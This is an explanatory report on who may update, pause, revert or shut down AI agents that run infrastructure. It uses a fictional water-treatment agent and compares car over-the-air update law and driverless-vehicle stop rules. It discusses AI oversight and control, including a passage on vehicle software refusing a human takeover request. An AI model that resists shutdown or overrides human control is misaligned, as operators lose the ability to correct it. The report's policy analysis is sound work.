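# Who should hold update and shutdown authority over AI agents embedded in infrastructure

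## What are update authority and shutdown authority?

Update authority is the right to change a running system's software or behaviour, including when and how to change it. Shutdown authority is the right to limit, pause or stop the system and to decide when it may start again. Engineers have long dealt with both, but AI agents make them harder to assign. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools or controls with limited human involvement. When an agent helps to run a waterworks or a power grid, the company that maintains the agent, the organisation that runs the plant and the public authority that oversees the sector all have some claim to each right.

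Suppose a water utility supplying a mid-sized town uses an AI agent at its treatment plant. The agent reads the plant's sensors every few minutes and sets the pump speed and chlorine dose. The utility hired another company, an integrator, to build the agent around a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the servers of a third company, the model vendor, and the plant reaches it over a network. One Saturday night the model vendor replaces the model with a newer version, and by morning the agent is setting the chlorine dose too low. Someone has to stop the agent, and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to decide whether to restore the old model.

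The model vendor knows how it trained the model and hears about faults from all its customers, though it has probably never seen this plant. The integrator knows the instructions and connections it wrote. Each company's responsibilities depend largely on its contract. The utility is the operator, and it knows things neither company does, such as how the river changes after heavy rain and which valve sticks. It controls the site, the staff and the switches on the panel, and it is accountable to its customers for safe water. The regulator, a public authority with legal power over the product, the operator or the sector, sees incidents at many utilities. It can issue orders and is publicly accountable for how it uses that power, but it does not operate the pumps.

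The utility is fictional, but real utilities commonly divide work this way. K-water, a public water company, runs the Hwaseong plant in South Korea, but outside contractors led by BizData built the plant's software for chemical dosing and pump scheduling, according to BlueDot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*.

### Authority, capacity, duty and liability

Authority is a right to decide, capacity is the technical ability to carry out the decision, duty is an obligation to act, and liability means having to pay or face a penalty when things go wrong. On that Sunday morning, no single party holds all four, though people often talk as if one did.

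The utility's shift supervisor has the authority to stop the agent and some capacity to do it, since she can switch the dosing pumps to manual at the panel. Only the model vendor can bring back Saturday's model. The vendor can also cut off the agent at every utility it serves by closing their accounts, although no utility gave it the authority to decide how a town's water plant runs. The integrator has a remote login and could rewrite the agent's instructions within minutes. If its contract requires the utility's consent first, it has the capacity to make that change alone but not the authority. The regulator may have the authority to order the utility to disconnect the agent, but it cannot disconnect the agent itself.

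The utility still has a duty to supply safe water after another company changes the model. Liability may be allocated differently. If the contract caps what the vendors owe, the utility could pay for a change it did not request and could not refuse. Duty without capacity is probably the worst of these mismatches, because the utility has only one crude remedy: disconnecting the agent and hoping to manage without it.

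Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. Responsibility can also be unclear within a single organisation. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that a participant at a 2024 workshop on AI in critical infrastructure described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another.

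Public bodies mostly tell operators to settle these matters by contract. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, which the US standards institute NIST defines as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". The agencies want operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, and to specify when AI features can be disabled, "with control given to the operator". In *AI Guardrails #3*, Bochman tells water utilities to build their own AI safety governance before deployment, because he expects neither the federal government nor the AI industry to do it for them.

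### What an update can change

An agent has more parts than a model. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, breaks a typical agent into an LLM, instructions, tools and memory. Filters and ordinary code surround these. Different people can usually change different parts:

| Part | At the water utility | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's responses | A newer model interprets cloudy-water readings differently | Model vendor |
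| Standing instructions: text that goes to the model with every task | "Ask the shift supervisor before changing the dose by more than a tenth" | Integrator, sometimes the operator |
| Filters: separate checks that block certain inputs or outputs | A check that rejects any dose above a ceiling | Model vendor on its own servers, integrator at the plant |
| Tool permissions: what the agent may read or control | The agent may set pump speeds but only read chlorine levels | Integrator or operator |
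| Ordinary code: the programs around the model | Software that turns the agent's answer into a pump command | Integrator |

Memory complicates update authority because the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next can change the agent's behaviour without anyone issuing an update.

### Degrees of stopping

Stopping an agent can be partial or complete. The mildest step is to throttle it, for example by letting it change the chlorine dose only slightly each hour. The utility could also remove a single permission, so that the agent still controls the pumps but not the chlorine dose. Suspending the agent pauses its task so that it can resume later. Shutting it down ends the task and cancels its access to the plant. Someone can also revert it to an earlier version that worked.

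The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, covers much of this range. The agencies recommend live interruption of tasks, rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to a known-good version. A stop also has to apply to work the agent has already set in motion, as Water Online's November 2026 guest column *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues. If the agent has scheduled a valve to close at 3 a.m., halting the agent at midnight may leave the valve command in the queue.

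Reverting an agent to an earlier version is hard to classify, because it is both a way of stopping bad behaviour and an update. A utility with full shutdown authority and no update authority can turn the agent off but has no right to restore last week's version. Removing one of the agent's permissions raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Any scheme that gives the two powers to different parties must specify who may revert an agent or remove its permissions.

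A stop should leave the plant in what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. For a waterworks, this rarely means turning everything off. Turning off the chlorine pumps would send water without disinfectant to the town, and turning off the main pumps would lower the pressure, so dirty water from the surrounding soil could enter through leaks in the pipes. A safe state would more likely keep the pumps running under a simple controller that doses chlorine in proportion to flow, within fixed limits, while staff watch the readings.

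That simple controller is the fallback, which takes over when the agent stops. CISA and its partners advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when the agent stops. A fallback that worked when the agent was installed may therefore be much weaker three years later.

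### How a signed update reaches a machine

Some of the agent's software sits at the plant, on a small computer that links the hosted model to the pumps. A typical update to that computer travels like this:

1. The integrator builds a new version and tests it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should hold.
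3. It places the file on a server, together with the signature, a version number and a list of the devices the file suits.
4. The computer at the plant checks the server from time to time, finds the new version and downloads it.
5. The computer verifies the signature with a matching public key already stored on it, and computes the hash again. If either check fails, it discards the file. Many devices also refuse versions older than the one they run, so that an attacker cannot reinstall software with a known hole.
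6. The computer installs the new version beside the old one, either at once or after the operator approves, then restarts and tests itself. If the test fails, it goes back to the old version.
7. It reports the result. In a staged rollout, the integrator sends the update to a few plants first and to the rest only if those reports look good.

A valid signature shows that someone with the integrator's key approved this exact file, but not that the file is good or that the key is still held only by authorized people.

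Other parties can influence this process if they are given the authority to do so. The operator can withhold approval at step 6. A regulator can demand to examine a change before step 3, as vehicle update rules require in some cases, but it has no role in the ordinary commercial arrangement.

The path also doesn't cover the part of the agent that failed on Saturday night. A hosted model's weights stay on the model vendor's servers. When the vendor changes them, the plant sends the same kind of request and gets a different answer. The utility receives no file that it could inspect or hold back. Its main protection would be version pinning, which keeps the agent on one fixed model until the operator chooses to move, but this is available only if the vendor offers it.

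### Where agents already act, and where they advise

The best-documented case of AI running infrastructure directly is in water treatment. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the pilot at Hwaseong was completed in April 2022, and the AI there turns pumps on and off. Every one to five minutes, the system analyses plant readings and sets valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes, according to an October 2025 K-water presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025). For chemicals, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose for that type and injects it. Operators working from laboratory tests and reference tables took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

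Shin puts the savings at nearly $7 million a year and lists 43 plants in the national expansion, but doesn't say how many run all eight processes on their own. Those are the operator's own figures, but outsiders have seen the plant at work. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited Hwaseong, describes AI there as running the major treatment processes, from inlet valves to chemical dosing. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government noted that people were minimally involved in setting dosing rates, though the plant still had 25 employees working in shifts. K-water (2025) plans to expand unmanned operation in steps, and Busan Metropolitan City aims to complete the AI infrastructure for one of its water plants in 2029.

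None of this needed an LLM. The models Shin names are conventional machine learning, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees. They were trained on one to three years of the plants' own data. Whether the result counts as an AI agent depends partly on the definition. It pursues a goal through physical controls with little human involvement, which is enough for CISA's broad definition. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mainly mean LLM-based systems.

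Public accounts of AI in electric power describe systems that advise human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives recommendations to human operators. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (July 2026) reports US Energy Department funding for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Those tools could go further than advice. Even advice can become hard to give up. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York, after auditing its utilities' use of AI, cited risk in a "growing dependency".

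CISA and its partners describe some modern industrial controllers that run small, pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of AI acting directly in transport.

There is much less evidence that LLM agents control infrastructure. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology among the uses reported by 2024. In December 2025 CISA and its partners wrote that LLMs were still typically used in business networks rather than in the plant itself, and that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". By May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described agents as increasingly used across critical infrastructure, but their examples involve procurement, customer support and software patching, and they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.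 *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, a 2026 HSToday opinion piece by a former senior CIA official, says AI already manages energy distribution but names no utility where this happens.

The fictional utility therefore goes further than documented practice, and putting an LLM in charge of chlorine contradicts current official advice. A real utility may soon do the same. According to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025), K-water announced on 24 October 2025 that it would work with OpenAI on language models for the water sector and on frameworks for autonomous plant operation. K-water already lets software set its chlorine doses, and OpenAI sells hosted models.

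## Who controls software updates to cars?

Carmakers have been updating the software of cars on the road for more than a decade, long enough for governments to write detailed rules. In Europe, the United States and China, the carmaker writes and sends each update. The three regimes differ mainly in when a public authority intervenes. European and Chinese authorities must approve some updates in advance, while the American authority usually acts after a defect appears. Owners have little say anywhere, and a company that runs 500 taxis has hardly more than a private owner.

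### Certifying the carmaker

European car regulation is based on type approval, in which a public authority certifies that a vehicle design meets the rules before cars are sold. Separate UN regulations cover steering, brakes, lights and other systems. The authority tests an example of the design, and the carmaker may then sell any number of identical cars. Over-the-air updates disrupt this arrangement because the maker can change a car's steering software three years after selling it, and the car then no longer matches the approved design.

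UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, mainly certifies a carmaker's processes for managing software updates. It requires a software update management system, which covers how updates are prepared, checked, recorded and delivered (the text is reproduced in Glama's *un-r156.json*). The carmaker describes these processes to an approval authority and shows that they work. It also signs a declaration that it will maintain them, using the form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules.) If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer complies. If a certificate merely expires, the approvals of existing vehicle types stay valid.

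Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) audits manufacturers' management systems and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The agency names ISO 24089, an international standard for software update engineering, as the closest match to Regulation 156. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but it is a recognised way to produce the evidence auditors want. The authority, or a laboratory working for it, must also test a vehicle of each type to confirm that the manufacturer has built what it described.

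The EU began applying the regulation in July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send updates that affect approved features. By July 2026 it also covered new cars of older types whose makers send such updates.

### Who decides whether an update needs approval

Under Regulation 156, the carmaker determines whether an update must go to the approval authority before release. For each update, the maker must assess whether it affects any type-approved system, and whether it adds, alters or switches on a function that the car lacked when the authority approved it. The maker must also consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. If the approval is unaffected, the authority need not see the update before release. An authority that had to examine every update would soon become a bottleneck,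 and urgent security repairs would have to wait alongside cosmetic changes.

The power to decide whether an update needs approval is probably the most important in the regulation. It belongs to the carmaker, which has the most to gain from a quick answer because an application for approval takes time and may fail. As a safeguard, the maker must record every update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, whether the maker sought approval for the change, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. The authority can ask to see these records. It can also withdraw the certificate of a maker that misjudges its updates, but it might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty over one doubtful classification.

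Regulation 156 also introduced an identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation and SWIN for software identification number. In an example from the certification company UL Solutions, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79", because steering falls under Regulation 79, followed by the maker's own number for that version of the software. If an update leads to a new or extended approval, the maker must change the identifier. The maker also keeps a register of all the software behind each identifier, with hashes or similar data that would reveal an alteration. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port to find out which approved software the car should contain.

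### Consent and information

Regulation 156 requires carmakers to be able to inform the user about an update, but it does not require them to ask for consent. Before installation, the maker must be able to tell the user what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable in the meantime and how to install it safely. Afterwards, it must be able to tell the user whether the installation worked. Many cars prompt the driver to press a button first, either because the maker chose this or because another law, such as consumer or privacy law, requires it.

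Even the duty to inform is weaker than it looks, because the regulation defines a "vehicle user" as a driver, an owner, a fleet manager's employee, an authorised technician or one of the carmaker's own employees. On a literal reading, a carmaker could comply by being able to inform its own workshop. An authority might well reject that reading, but such a broad definition suggests that the drafters did not mean to give owners a veto.

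An update that needs skilled work to finish, such as recalibrating a sensor, can go ahead only when someone with that skill is present or in control of the process. That person doesn't have to be the car's owner.

### A steering update from start to finish

Suppose drivers complain that the steering of a popular hatchback gets heavy at parking speed. The maker believes new power-steering software will fix this and wants to send it to 200,000 cars already on European roads.

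1. The carmaker decides that the software should change. It writes the new version, or has a supplier write it, and tests the result. No authority takes part.
2. The carmaker decides whether the change affects the steering approval. Here it probably does, because the motor will help the driver by a different amount and the old test results may no longer describe the car. If the maker concludes otherwise, it records that conclusion and skips to step 5.
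3. The approval authority decides whether to accept the change. It may find that the modified steering still fits the existing approval, or it may demand a new test report from a technical service, a laboratory that tests on its behalf. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, traced this route from the maker's application through the authority to cars in the field. It is the only step at which a public body can block the update in advance.
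4. The carmaker gives the approved software a new RX79 identifier and updates its register.
5. The carmaker selects the cars. It checks the last known hardware and software of each one to make sure that the update will fit.
6. The carmaker decides how to tell users, and whether to let them choose a time or decline.
7. The car checks conditions that the carmaker has set. The battery must hold enough charge to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. If installing while driving could be dangerous, the car must prevent anyone from driving it until the update finishes.
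8. If the installation fails or stops halfway, the car returns to the previous version or enters a safe state. The carmaker decided which when it designed the system. The car then reports the result.

Step 8 covers only updates that fail to install. If an update installs correctly but makes the steering worse, Regulation 156 gives the owner no right to the previous version, just as the water utility had no right to Saturday's model. The carmaker would have to send the old software as a new update, starting again at step 2. Carmakers sometimes release faulty updates that pass all their own checks, and the safeguards against this are largely their own.

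Regulation 156 does not give anyone the power to order an update. In the EU, that power comes from the general law on vehicle approval, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which lets national authorities require corrective action and, if necessary, a recall. Authorities can require a specific software version by a set date. For tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' time at the wheel, the Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists each vulnerable version, its required replacement and the deadline. The equipment maker still produces the software.

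### Changes since 2025

The original Regulation 156 let carmakers skip the RXSWIN, a software identifier, if they declared their software versions to the authority in another way. In November 2025 the UN forum adopted a revision, known as the 01 series of amendments. Of the 43 countries and other parties present, 42 voted in favour and none against, according to *UN R156*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the aim as introducing requirements for the use of the identifier. According to a later GlobalAutoRegs entry, a working paper interprets these requirements to mean that a carmaker updating cars already on the road must assign an identifier for every UN approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates to the system concerned.

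The change will take time to apply in practice. UN amendments enter into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months, and national rules then have to be updated. A Belgian circular, FPS Mobility and Transport's *Omzendbrief DRV/2026-03* (2026), still applies the original version to new vehicles from 7 July 2026.

Cars already on the road cause most of the remaining difficulty, because type approval was designed for new ones. Zastrow listed the mismatch between approval law and national registration law as an open problem in 2021, and it is still only partly solved. For example, if steering rules tighten in 2027, regulators need to decide which rules should apply to an update for a car sold in 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises one answer, which would let makers apply for separate approvals for the software in registered cars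 and in new cars. An approval could also stay open after production ends if the maker intends to keep updating the cars. The proposal would write software identification into the rules for steering, braking and several other systems. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party put an amended text on the agenda of its next session.

Germany and industry associations also disagree about which authority should be in charge. A maker can obtain its update-system certificate in one country and approval for a vehicle type in another. Germany reported a case in which this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and it wants the same authority to issue both. Associations of carmakers and suppliers object that a company using several authorities would then need several approvals of one management system. They would rather let authorities agree to accept each other's certificates. Task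 force minutes from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, record no consensus.

Germany's worry seems well founded, because an authority that approves a steering system relies on the maker to classify its updates honestly. It has good reason to look closely at how the maker does this. The industry objects mostly to the cost, which better sharing of audit findings might reduce. But sharing is also unsettled, and Japan asked the same task force whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval could expect access to the maker's register.

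### Protecting the update channel

Anyone who takes over a carmaker's update servers or signing keys can change its cars without the authority to do so. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect updates against tampering, and UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of the whole vehicle.

Regulation 155 works in a similar way. The carmaker sets up a cybersecurity management system, an authority audits it and issues a certificate for up to three years, and each vehicle type then needs its own approval. For each type, the maker must identify the risks, reduce them and test whether the protections work. These risks include forged updates, stolen keys and attacks that stop an urgent repair from reaching the cars.

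After selling a vehicle, the maker must still watch for attacks on it, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. If the authority finds the response ineffective, it can require the maker to correct it. Carmakers therefore need to keep some way of changing cars they sold years ago. An owner who permanently closed the update channel would interfere with the system that the regulation requires the maker to run.

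Suppliers write much of the software in a modern car, but the VCA notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. The manufacturer must identify the risks its suppliers bring and pass security requirements on to them, often by contract. The carmaker therefore answers to the authority for the code in a steering computer, even though the supplier may understand that code better than anyone. For AI agents, whose makers often build on another company's model, this is one of the more useful features of the vehicle rules, because the regulator always knows which company is responsible.

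### The United States

The United States has no type approval for cars. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no authority has to approve new steering software before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act after release. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the maker denies that a defect exists, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the maker can contest in court. Most makers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

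The maker keeps control of a car's software during a recall. It proposes the remedy, writes the code and sends it. NHTSA can find a remedy inadequate and demand a better one, but it does not write or distribute the replacement.

In July 2023, NHTSA began looking into complaints about heavy or lost steering in 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (Quartz, 2026). Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and repaired them with a remote software update, and NHTSA closed its analysis in June 2026. Under Regulation 156, the question of whether the repair needed approval would have come up before any car received it. The American system let Tesla release the software as soon as it was ready, but the process still took almost three years, most of it spent establishing that there was a defect.

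### The Tesla Autopilot recall

The best-known software recall concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. According to Teslarati, NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 and identified at least 13 crashes before closing it. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a defect report covering every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

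Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update. It added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and when the driver used it off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer. Tesla designed this new power to suspend one of the car's functions, and the cars' buyers had no part in the decision.

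NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, had the remedy by the end of 2025. Recalls that need a workshop visit usually reach a much smaller share. But over-the-air repairs can also leave some cars unrepaired for years. Almost 24,000 cars still lacked this update two years later, and fewer than 2,000 had received it in the final quarter.

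The update's effect on drivers' safety is much less certain. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and some of the agency's own tests had raised concerns. *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (F&I and Showroom, 2024) reported that part of the remedy required the driver to opt in and that the driver could later reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made further changes in later updates without including them in the recall.

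It is not clear whether the query has produced a finding. The quarterly figures count only installations, so they cannot show whether the update changed how people drive. The opt-in also shows a weakness in relying on user consent. Owners usually want the right to refuse an update, but this one was issued because some drivers were misusing the system, and those drivers are perhaps the least likely to accept new limits. Other people on the road bear part of the risk but have no say in whether the update is installed.

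In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 driverless Waymo vehicles after some had broken the rules around school buses, CBT News reports. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had completed a software remedy a year earlier. Waymo is both the vendor and the operator, so no driver could have declined the repair.

### China

China combines advance approval with strong recall powers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) controls which vehicles may enter the market, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles recalls. Since 2022 carmakers have had to file over-the-air updates with MIIT before releasing them. What follows depends on the update:

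- If it leaves the car's approved technical parameters alone, the maker can release it after filing.
- If it changes parameters that concern safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the maker must also show that the car still meets the rules.
- If it adds automated driving of level 3 or above, where the driver may stop watching the road in some conditions, MIIT has to approve it.

Unlike Regulation 156, the Chinese rules require carmakers to report minor updates to the ministry too. If a European maker wrongly classes a steering change as minor, there may be no record of it outside the company. A Chinese maker has to file that classification with the ministry, which can challenge it. Filing takes much less work than approval for both sides, but a ministry that receives thousands of filings will probably read few of them closely.

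China's mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and types approved earlier have until January 2028 to comply. Much of it resembles UN Regulation 156, including the management system, the software identification numbers and the rules for failed installations. It appears to go further in protecting users, who must confirm an over-the-air update before it runs and must be able to unlock the doors from inside during the update.

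Chinese regulators tightened control over car software updates in 2025. In February, MIIT and SAMR told carmakers in a joint notice to test updates fully before release. A maker that uses an update to remove a safety defect must also file a recall plan with SAMR, which makes it harder to fix a dangerous fault quietly and call it an improvement. In April, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, MIIT reportedly told carmakers to stop testing unfinished features on customers and to send fewer updates. A draft notice in August would bar makers from using updates to conceal defects.

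Wherever cars are easy to update, makers have less reason to finish them before selling them, because they can repair them later. These measures respond to that problem. Stricter filing requirements may reduce it, but they could also delay good repairs.

### What owners and fleet operators can decide

Owners influence updates mainly by delaying them. An owner who never connects the car to a network, or never presses the install button, can often keep the old software for a while, but only if the maker has designed the car to wait for those steps. An owner usually can't accept a security repair and decline a new menu that arrives in the same package, and normally can't get an older version from anyone except the maker.

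Car owners who refuse a software update can lose the use of their car. After Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, German registration offices barred some cars from the road because their owners had declined the compulsory software update, and courts upheld such bans. U.S. federal law does not require private owners to accept a recall repair.

Regulation 156 mentions a fleet manager's employee only as one kind of "vehicle user", with the same claim to information as any other. Fleet operators may deserve more say over updates, since a delivery company knows its routes, its drivers and when its vans are idle, and a bad update could stop its whole business in one night. The United States gives some fleets less freedom than private owners, because larger rental companies may not rent out a recalled car until it has been repaired. A fleet operator that wants to test an update on five vans before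 the other 495 receive it has to negotiate for that right with the carmaker.

| Power over an update | UN Regulation 156 and EU law | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Carmaker | Carmaker | Carmaker |
| Approve before release | Approval authority if the update affects type approval, otherwise the carmaker | Carmaker | MIIT for level 3 automated driving and above; the carmaker files other updates, with evidence if approved parameters change |
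| Install | Carmaker, under conditions it sets | Carmaker, often after the owner accepts | Carmaker, after the user confirms |
| Refuse | Approval authority can refuse approval; Regulation 156 gives the owner no veto | Owner can often decline; no authority reviews the update first | MIIT can refuse approval; the user can withhold confirmation |
| Compel | National authorities can require corrective action or a recall | NHTSA can order a recall, but the carmaker designs the remedy | SAMR can order a recall |
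| Reverse | Carmaker; the car may restore the old version itself if installation fails | Carmaker | Carmaker; the car may restore the old version itself if installation fails |

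## Who can stop a driverless vehicle?

A regulator can take away a company's permission to run driverless vehicles, and the company can send a stop command to its whole fleet. A police officer can order one car to pull over, and a passenger can press a button to end the trip. In nearly all these cases, the company's staff or software carries out the stop. Driverless vehicles are the closest working precedent for AI agents in infrastructure, because the software makes the driving decisions and there may be nobody on board who can take over.

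### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum behind Regulation 156 adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within limits the manufacturer declares, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The rules cover cars that drive themselves on a motorway while the driver looks away, and taxis with nobody at the wheel.

The two UN regulations on automated driving serve different groups of countries, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for places with type approval, such as the EU and Japan, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. A country that decides not to use the template should tell the UN forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for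 Comment* (2026). Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the template into law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

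The new rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely more on three other things:

- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer sets up procedures for finding and reducing risks, from early development until the last car leaves the road. Internal and external auditors check them.
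- **A safety case.** This is a structured argument, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer watches how its cars behave after sale and tells the authorities about dangerous events.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists collisions, cyber incidents, emergency manoeuvres, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the declared limits among the events to report. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

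The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that nobody has defined how safe a competent and careful driver is. A regulator that wants to ground a fleet for driving badly may therefore have to show that the fleet falls below a standard with no numerical threshold. It would probably be easier for the regulator to act on a missed report or a failed audit, which are simpler to prove but are weaker evidence of danger on the road.

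### Who may switch the system off

Vehicles under the new rules must support remote termination, in which someone at a distance disables the driving system and it stays off until authorisation is restored. A British working paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes this from remote fleet management (observing the cars), remote assistance (giving the system information while it keeps driving) and remote driving (driving the car from elsewhere). GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination.

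Sandhu and colleagues describe the capability but do not say who may order its use. The capability will normally lie with the manufacturer, which has to build the function and protect the communication channel. The right to order its use probably depends on national law and on the powers of the authority that approved the vehicle.

Those powers may belong only to the authority that approved the vehicle. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether paragraph 17 of the draft, on the competencies of approval authorities, also covered authorities that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that it covered only the authority that granted the approval, according to session reports reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. If Germany approved a driverless taxi and the taxis started blocking ambulances in Madrid, Spain could not use paragraph 17 against them under Britain's reading.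 It would have to ask Germany to act or rely on its own traffic and product safety law.

When the system can't continue, the car has to reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, roughly a safe state. A Canadian paper gives three examples: stopped in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. These differ greatly in how much danger they pose to the people inside and to other traffic. A British paper from September 2026 names remote termination as one reason for such a stop and lists open questions, including when the driving feature should stay off afterwards.

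Police officers and other "road safety agents" get a more direct power. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, the system needs to detect and respond to their instructions, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a road. The instructions may come through lights, sirens, speech or written signs. A manufacturer can also comply by having remote staff intervene or by letting the officer drive the car.

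A person inside a driverless car may have limited power to take control of it. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to make clear that the system need not start handing over control whenever a user asks. In some vehicles, it would do so only if it determined that the user was available to drive. It could also take back full control during the handover if the car was not being driven safely. GlobalAutoRegs lists these as proposals from September and October 2026, so they may change.

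Rules that let a vehicle's software refuse a human instruction make sense when a drunk passenger wants to drive. But they rely on the judgement of the same software that the person may be trying to turn off. A request to stop is easier to grant than a request to drive, because nobody has to be fit to take over.

### Updates to an approved driving system

Manufacturers must maintain processes for software updates, much as they do under Regulation 156. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the new rules are also based on the assumption that a system will not learn on the road in ways that change its driving. Every change in behaviour should therefore come from a software version that the manufacturer tested and released.

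Regulators have not yet agreed on how large a change to a driving system should trigger a new assessment. The work planned for the drafting group's second phase includes "system updates and thresholds". GlobalAutoRegs lists that phase as starting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

The question is hardest for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task. Japan has warned the group that these systems are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. An engineer who changes conventional steering software can usually say which functions the change affects, but retraining an end-to-end model to make better left turns might also alter how it responds to cyclists.

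The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies develop and change their AI, partly to avoid repeating approval for each new model. This would extend the trust carmakers already have under Regulation 156 to changes whose effects they can't fully trace. An authority that retested every model would also struggle to trace those effects, and would have less information. The best protection may be monitoring after release, provided somebody can stop the fleet quickly when it shows a problem.

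### Britain's two licences

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly than the UN rules do. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts, so it is also responsible for any updates this requires.

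If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, the Act also requires a licensed operator. The operator must detect and deal with problems during a journey, such as a breakdown or a car stuck across a junction. A bus company could therefore run vehicles that use a start-up's software, and each company would hold its own permission from the state.

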